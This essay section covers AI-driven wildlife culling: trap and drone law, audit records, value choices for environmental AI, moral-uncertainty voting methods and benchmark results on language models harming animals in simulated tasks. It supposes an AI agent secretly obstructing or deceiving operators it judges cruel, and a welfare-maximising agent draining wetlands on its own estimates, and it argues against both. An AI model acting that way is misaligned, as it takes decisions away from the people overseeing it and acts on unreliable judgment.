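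A cat can't recognise respect in being shot any more than in being sprayed with gel. Anyone who believes that cats are persons, as Wallach and her co-authors do, will object to both the Felixer and the ranger's rifle. Part of the argument still holds, because it concerns the people who kill. Managers who never look at the pictures show that they don't much care which animals die.

Sparrow worries that robots make war more likely because they put no soldiers at risk. Similarly, convenient traps may lead people to kill more animals.

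### Legal duties

Several laws limit how people may kill wildlife. EU Regulation 1143/2014, which covers listed invasive species, requires member states to spare targeted animals avoidable pain, distress or suffering and to have due regard to non-target species. In long-term management, sparing the targeted animals must not compromise effectiveness, so member states don't have to use a gentler method that fails to control the species. For certain native species, the EU's Habitats Directive restricts non-selective traps, electronic devices capable of killing, and killing from aircraft.

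New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 allows people to hunt and kill pests but prohibits wilful or reckless ill-treatment of wild animals, with an allowance for accepted practice. Anyone who sets a trap to catch an animal alive must have it checked daily. This duty doesn't cover kill traps, so an agency may leave them unchecked for much longer. In Australia, each state has its own welfare law. In New South Wales, people who trap or shoot animals have a defence to a cruelty charge if they inflicted no unnecessary pain.

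Whether the device itself needs approval depends on how it kills. Australia's pesticides regulator must authorise poison products such as the Felixer's gel but doesn't regulate traps that strike the animal. New Zealand's humaneness test for traps is voluntary, though the government can restrict or ban a trap. Britain requires approval for most spring traps and often approves them only for use in a tunnel. An AI trap that works in the open might not qualify there, even if it were safer.

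Drones face separate rules. US law prohibits flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator authorises it. In the EU's lowest-risk category, drones may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything, so an operator who wants to spread poison needs specific permission.

These provisions all apply in the same way whether a person or a program identified the animal. A manager could comply with all of them and still be unable to explain why a device fired at a koala. Permits often add local conditions, and the law changes, so someone should check the permit and the current law before arming a device.

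### A record that an outsider can check

For each device, an auditor should be able to find the following.

1. **Target list.** This gives the species, the reason for killing it at this site, and any exempt animals, such as tagged pets. For a native species it also gives the density at which killing should end.
2. **Threshold.** The record shows the confidence score that allows the device to fire, who chose it, and which software version it applies to. After an update, the device goes back to recording without killing until someone has tested it again.
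3. **Test period.** The dates, the number of passes by each species and every error belong here.
4. **Logged images.** The device keeps a picture of every firing and every animal it ignored. Someone other than the operator reviews all the firings and a random sample of the rest. If it fired at a wallaby, the picture may show whether there was mud on the lens or the software failed in clear view, and those faults need different repairs.
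5. **Stop conditions.** The manager writes these before arming the device. They might include any firing at a protected animal that the dose or blow could kill, a blocked camera, two weeks in which nobody has read the images, and a fixed end date.
6. **A named person responsible.** This person needs the authority to switch the device off, enough paid time to read the images, and a deputy for absences. Nobody whose income depends on the number of kills or on sales of the device should have the job. In the Queensland rainforest it could be the ranger with the shovel, provided that his agency lets him turn the Felixer off when his superiors would rather keep it running.

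## Choosing the values of an environmental AI

The person responsible for a Felixer has already chosen its target, poison and site, so the device doesn't need values for deciding whether a cat should die. Software that gives advice or makes plans is harder to set up, because people use it in situations its developers never considered. Its recommendations in those situations depend on values that someone chose for it or that it learned from its training data.

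### A tool, an adviser and an agent

A tool, such as the Felixer or the planning program prioritizr, pursues a fixed goal. Its values are its target list, objective function and constraints, and a manager can read all of them. It needs the right formula and a person who notices when that formula no longer fits the situation.

An AI adviser answers questions. Today it is usually a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more of it. Nothing dies unless someone acts on its answers, so it mainly needs to be accurate about the facts and open about what people dispute. But no answer can mention everything. If a ranger asks how to clear rats from an island and gets a list of three poisons and no traps, the list reflects a value judgement that the ranger may not notice. A popular model could give thousands of managers the same bias, far more people than a biased consultant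 would mislead.

An agent plans and acts, for example by ordering bait, flying drones and moving traps. It will meet animals and people that its instructions don't mention, so it needs values that cover side effects as well as the goal. It also needs a rule for when to stop and ask.

### An AI left alone with a wild place

In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis imagined a "wildness creator", a learning system that controls machinery at a site and works out its own ways to keep the place wild. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017) quotes their description of its purpose, which includes "countering all forms of human influence". Yong suggests in *Artificial Intelligence* that it might block artificial light, redirect water, destroy litter or send drones to cull introduced species.

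Cantrell and two coauthors don't recommend building the learning system they proposed, and Cantrell told Yong that the proposal was partly tongue-in-cheek. They wanted to expose a problem with current conservation practice. Ellis thinks that people who try to maintain natural places tend to over-curate them until everything matches what their culture values. A learning system might find methods that no person would think of, much as AlphaGo found new moves in the board game Go.

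But Go has rules that define winning. Inhabiting the Anthropocene makes a similar comparison with a driverless car, which has a destination and must obey the rules of the road. The wildness creator has neither a clear goal nor clear limits. It could protect rare species, keep common ones common, or preserve a particular mix. If one species became unusually abundant, someone would need to have decided whether the system may cull it or reduce its fertility. In their reply to the proposal, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), Victor Galaz and a co-author pointed out that choosing among such goals always involves values.

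Removing human influence is also a human goal, and often a doubtful one. Where people have burned grassland for thousands of years and the plants now depend on the fires, the system would have to put them out. The ecologist Eric Higgs told Yong that conservation succeeds only when people are invested in caring for the land, and that the wildness creator conflicts with this.

The animals would also adapt to the machine. Suppose it brings water whenever a herd gathers at a dry pool. Herds that gather there will raise more young, and after enough generations the site may have animals that depend on the machine and are hardly wild.

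### What AI ethics has said about animals and nature

Most statements of AI ethics give no help with these choices. *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe, 2021) reports that 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles paid no attention to nonhumans, and neither did 40 of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. The figures for developers come from surveys made by 2020, so they don't cover the much longer statements some developers have since published about how their models should behave.

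Owe proposes that the main objective of AI should be to enhance the flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment". This would be better than saying nothing, but the two goals conflict on Rakiura. An AI that followed the proposal would have a reason to save the pukunui and a reason to spare the cats, with no guidance on which matters more. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, the paper deliberately leaves out how much weight nonhumans should get relative to people. That weight could matter a great deal, since *Nonhuman value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) argues that the value people give to nonhumans can dominate the choice of goals for advanced AI.

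Much work on AI safety aims to align AI with human values or interests. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, call this focus on humans potentially problematic but admit that alternatives may be hard to implement. One difficulty is that possums, unlike people, can't correct a system that misreads their wishes, so any AI that serves possums has to rely on some person's theory of what is good for them.

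Training data is another source of values. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesist bias in AI*, argue that AI learns from human behaviour to treat similar animals very differently, and then makes that treatment harder to change. Their examples mostly contrast farmed animals with pets. In conservation, a model trained on many pest-control manuals may label an animal a "pest" as if that were a settled fact. Hagendorff and his co-authors, who include Peter Singer, want AI to represent the world as it should be in such cases. Callicott could want the same thing but have a different world in mind, one with far fewer feral cats.

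### Serving species and ecosystems

A developer could tell the AI to protect species and ecosystems. This goal is fairly easy to measure, and it protects rare plants and insects that few people would otherwise defend.

Suppose an agent has money left after the urgent work is done, and calculates that poisoning 200,000 possums would raise a moth's chance of surviving the century from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent. Its goal gives no weight to the possums, so by that goal it should go ahead. Most conservationists would stop well before this because they care about other things too. The agent has no such stopping point unless someone supplies one, because no species is completely safe and there is always another small gain to pursue.

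People also threaten many species, so a developer would surely add a rule to protect people. The developer would then face the same question Callicott did, which is why the rule should protect only people.

### Serving sentient individuals

An AI that serves individual animals could refuse ever to harm them, or it could try to produce as much welfare as possible. An AI that refused to harm animals would leave rats on an island while they ate the last seabirds. That is a serious failure, but a manager can predict it and use another approach.

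The version that maximises welfare is much less predictable. It might genetically alter predators so that they no longer hunt, or feed them synthetic meat. Sandler and Palmer describe advocates who have proposed such interventions. These advocates want research first, but an agent whose sole goal was welfare would wait only if it estimated that waiting would lead to greater welfare.

Small errors in those estimates could decide whether a habitat exists. Take an invented pond where a million tadpoles hatch and 1,000 live to become frogs. Count each early death as −1 and each adult frog's life as *a*. The pond's total is

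1,000*a* − 999,000,

which is zero when *a* is 999. If a frog's life is worth 900 tadpole deaths, the agent should drain the pond. If it is worth 1,100, the agent should dig more ponds. Nobody can measure *a* well enough to tell these apart, and an agent that acted on its best guess might drain every wetland it managed.

### Carrying out the mandate and reporting conflicts

Alternatively, the AI could follow the lawful decisions of the responsible public body and report any conflict it detects between those decisions and the law, welfare rules or the evidence. Ministers can change the decisions, courts can overrule them and voters can object to them. This approach also prevents a software company in California from deciding how New Zealand manages its cats.

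The obvious problem is that a lawful mandate can be cruel, and reporting the conflict achieves little if only the agency that gave the order reads the report. Suppose an agency orders an agent to clear a valley of rats as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest legal method is a poison that takes ten days to kill. The agent reports the conflict, the agency acknowledges the report, and the agent lays the poison.

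It would help if the reports also went to someone outside the chain of command, such as an animal ethics committee, and if the agent openly declined to use methods beyond a published limit. But it shouldn't secretly obstruct the programme. An AI that deceived its operators whenever it judged them cruel would be only as safe as its judgment, and the pond shows how badly wrong that judgment could be.

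A mandate can also omit any mention of the animals that get in the way. This failure is probably more common, and the best evidence about language models, described below, concerns it.

### Several values and a few limits

The remaining answer is to give the AI several values, admit uncertainty about how they compare, and add limits that no trade-off may cross. Sandler and Palmer compare such limits to informed consent, which restricts how medical research is done but is not its aim.

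Some limits should appeal to both traditional and compassionate conservationists. Coghlan (2024), in *Wild animals, welfare and ethics*, lists points on which the two groups agree, including that lethal control is a problem when it lacks clear goals or strong evidence that it works. An agent could have a limit against any killing without both clear goals and such evidence.

Too many limits can leave an AI with no permitted option. This would happen in a case like Rakiura if the AI may never let a species die out and may never use a slow poison. Developers can avoid this conflict by writing each limit as a ban on something the AI does, so that it can always comply by stopping and calling a person. That person needs a deadline, because waiting for a committee that meets once a year could use up one of a bird's last three breeding seasons.

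The other danger is that the weights the AI gives to different values are hidden. Most real choices fall within the limits, and to make them the AI needs some way to compare a species' survival with the suffering of rats. Philosophers have proposed several methods for making decisions without knowing which moral theory is right, and two are simple enough to try on a single cull.

### One cull, weighted by credence

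The first method, which William MacAskill and other philosophers have defended, is to score every option under each theory, multiply each score by one's credence in that theory (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), and add up the results for each option.

In the earlier example of a seabird colony with 5,000 rats, poison adds 40 percentage points of survival and causes 240,000 hours of severe suffering, while traps add 32 points and cause 250 hours. We assume that leaving the rats alone adds no points and that the chicks they eat suffer for 20,000 hours. We ignore any chicks eaten while the rats are being killed.

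A program can't simply add these numbers. If it subtracts hours from points, traps score much higher than poison. If someone records the same suffering in centuries instead, 240,000 hours becomes about 0.27, and poison scores 39.7 to traps' 32. There is no natural exchange rate between a point of survival and an hour of suffering. A credence doesn't supply one, because it measures how likely a theory is to be true, not how much is at stake if it is.

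One common fix is to rescale each theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Suppose the manager has a credence of 0.5 in the view that species are what matters, 0.3 in the view that welfare is, and 0.2 in a rights view that forbids killing the rats.

| View | Credence | Poison | Traps | Leave the rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Welfare | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
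| Rights | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Traps are the better choice by a wide margin. They would still be better than poison if the manager's credence in the welfare view were anything more than a fifth of their credence in the species view, so the manager doesn't need to estimate these credences precisely.

But suppose the list also includes a slower poison that is as effective as the first but makes each rat suffer for ten days. It causes 1.2 million hours of suffering, so it becomes the worst option for welfare and scores 0. The original poison is fairly mild by comparison, so its welfare score rises from 0 to 0.8. Its total becomes 0.74, which beats the traps' 0.70. Adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the decision from traps to the original poison. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore control the result without changing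 the credences.

Rescaling also treats a prohibition as an ordinary preference. A rights theorist might insist that killing is infinitely bad, but then even a 1 per cent credence in that view would forbid every cull. If the program also treated extinction as infinitely bad, it would have no way to choose.

### The same cull before a parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so here the species view has 50 delegates, the welfare view 30 and the rights view 20. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. This gives a large delegation a reason to bargain with small ones.

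If everyone votes for their first choice, the species delegates expect

0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 32 + 0.2 × 0 = 29.6 points.

They would prefer a guarantee of traps, which gives 32. The welfare delegates want traps anyway. The rights delegates would lose their 20 per cent chance of sparing the rats, so they need something in return.

Suppose the agency is also considering shooting 20,000 rabbits on another island to gain one point of survival for a plant there. Only the species delegates favour this, so it has a 50 per cent chance of passing. The parliament could agree to trap the rats and spare the rabbits. The species delegates would then get 32 points instead of an expected 30.1, the rights delegates would see 5,000 animals killed instead of an expected 14,000, and the welfare delegates would avoid the use of poison. Every party would do better by its own standard, without anyone having to decide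 how many hours of suffering equal a point of survival.

This deal works only if the rights delegates are willing to count killings. A strict follower of Regan would refuse to sacrifice the rats for the rabbits. If the other delegates then found no alternative bargain, poison would win with 50 votes.

The slow poison also causes trouble in a parliament. It saves the colony just as effectively as the faster one, so the species delegates lose nothing by threatening to vote for it. The welfare delegates would expect about 604,000 hours of suffering if they resisted the threat, and about 196,000 if they gave in and joined a vote for the faster poison. A parliament therefore needs a rule against threats, and whoever writes the rules, assigns the seats and sets the agenda has a great deal of power.

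Both methods are more useful for testing how robust a decision is than for making it, because neither is reliable enough for an agent to act on alone. If reasonable changes to the credences, the scale or the list of options change the answer, the AI should show the person in charge how each view ranks the options and let that person decide.

### What language models do when an animal is in the way

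There seems to be no published test of what language models advise about culling or invasive species, though a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The closest evidence is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest under a mandate that didn't mention animals. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel. The models had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting any animals.

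In one version, the instructions said that the crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality", without defining morality. In the other, they listed only crops and teamwork. The table shows how often each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
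| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Hitting rocks damaged the tractor, and every model avoided nearly all of them, so they could all follow the controls. Without the word "morality", even the models that had spared nearly all the animals drove over most of them. A pest-control agent whose mandate covers only rats might also drive over a lizard on the track.

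The protection was also fragile. The instructions included four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When the researchers removed these points, Sonnet 5's rate of driving over animals fell from about 18 per cent to 3, and Gemini's from about 39 to 4. An agency's real instructions would probably be full of such details. Telling the models that their treatment of animals would be scored worked much better, with Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 both driving over fewer than 1 per cent. A manager should therefore write the animals into the goal and put any hard limit in separate software that can block the action.

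All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues think this is partly because farm animals are worth money. That is plausible, but the wild group included mice, rabbits and boars, which many farmers regard as pests, so the models may have picked up that attitude instead. Either explanation is worrying for a conservation agency. Brazilek and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Jotautaitė and others in which models tended to defend harm to farmed animals but not to other animals. The two studies grouped animals differently, but the contrast suggests that a model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it will do as an agent.

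The harvest was only a game, and its makers work for a group that wants AI to be more compassionate. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a more realistic setting, travel booking, with requests such as one for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time, and the worst 19 per cent. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

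The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so the low scores may show obedience to the customer more than indifference to animals. An AI could defer to the request in the same way when a manager asks for the fastest way to clear an island of rats. According to the paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk, which would give developers a reason to run such tests.

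Tests that only ask questions are closer to an adviser's work. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that discriminate between animals by species. On average, the models identified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist, but no model labelled more than 53.1 per cent morally wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on one's ethics, since a holist would want an adviser to accept some of these distinctions.

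An adviser's values can also change with its instructions. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse et al., 2024) reports an early test of ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.1, in which a model scored answers from 0 to 100 for how much they considered the animal's perspective. Answers about pigs averaged 4 under instructions to value animals only for their use to people, and 97 under instructions to take a Kantian view.

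Training can also change a model's values, but the change may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a 26-question test, while a model given more conventional training scored 40 per cent. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, so a manager should repeat any test after each update.

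Advice on culling would be easy to test directly. The tester could describe the seabird colony, keep the suffering the same, and vary how much more the birds' survival improves with poison than with traps. Suppose a model recommends poison when its advantage is three points and traps when it is two. Poison causes 239,750 more hours of suffering, so the model's advice implies that one point of survival is worth between about 80,000 and 120,000 hours, or roughly 1,700 to 2,500 poisoned rats. The tester could then change "introduced rats" to "native rats", or attribute the question to a hunter instead of a ranger, and see whether the figure changes. If it changes a great deal, the advice depends on something other than the birds' survival and the rats' suffering, and the manager should find out what before relying on it.
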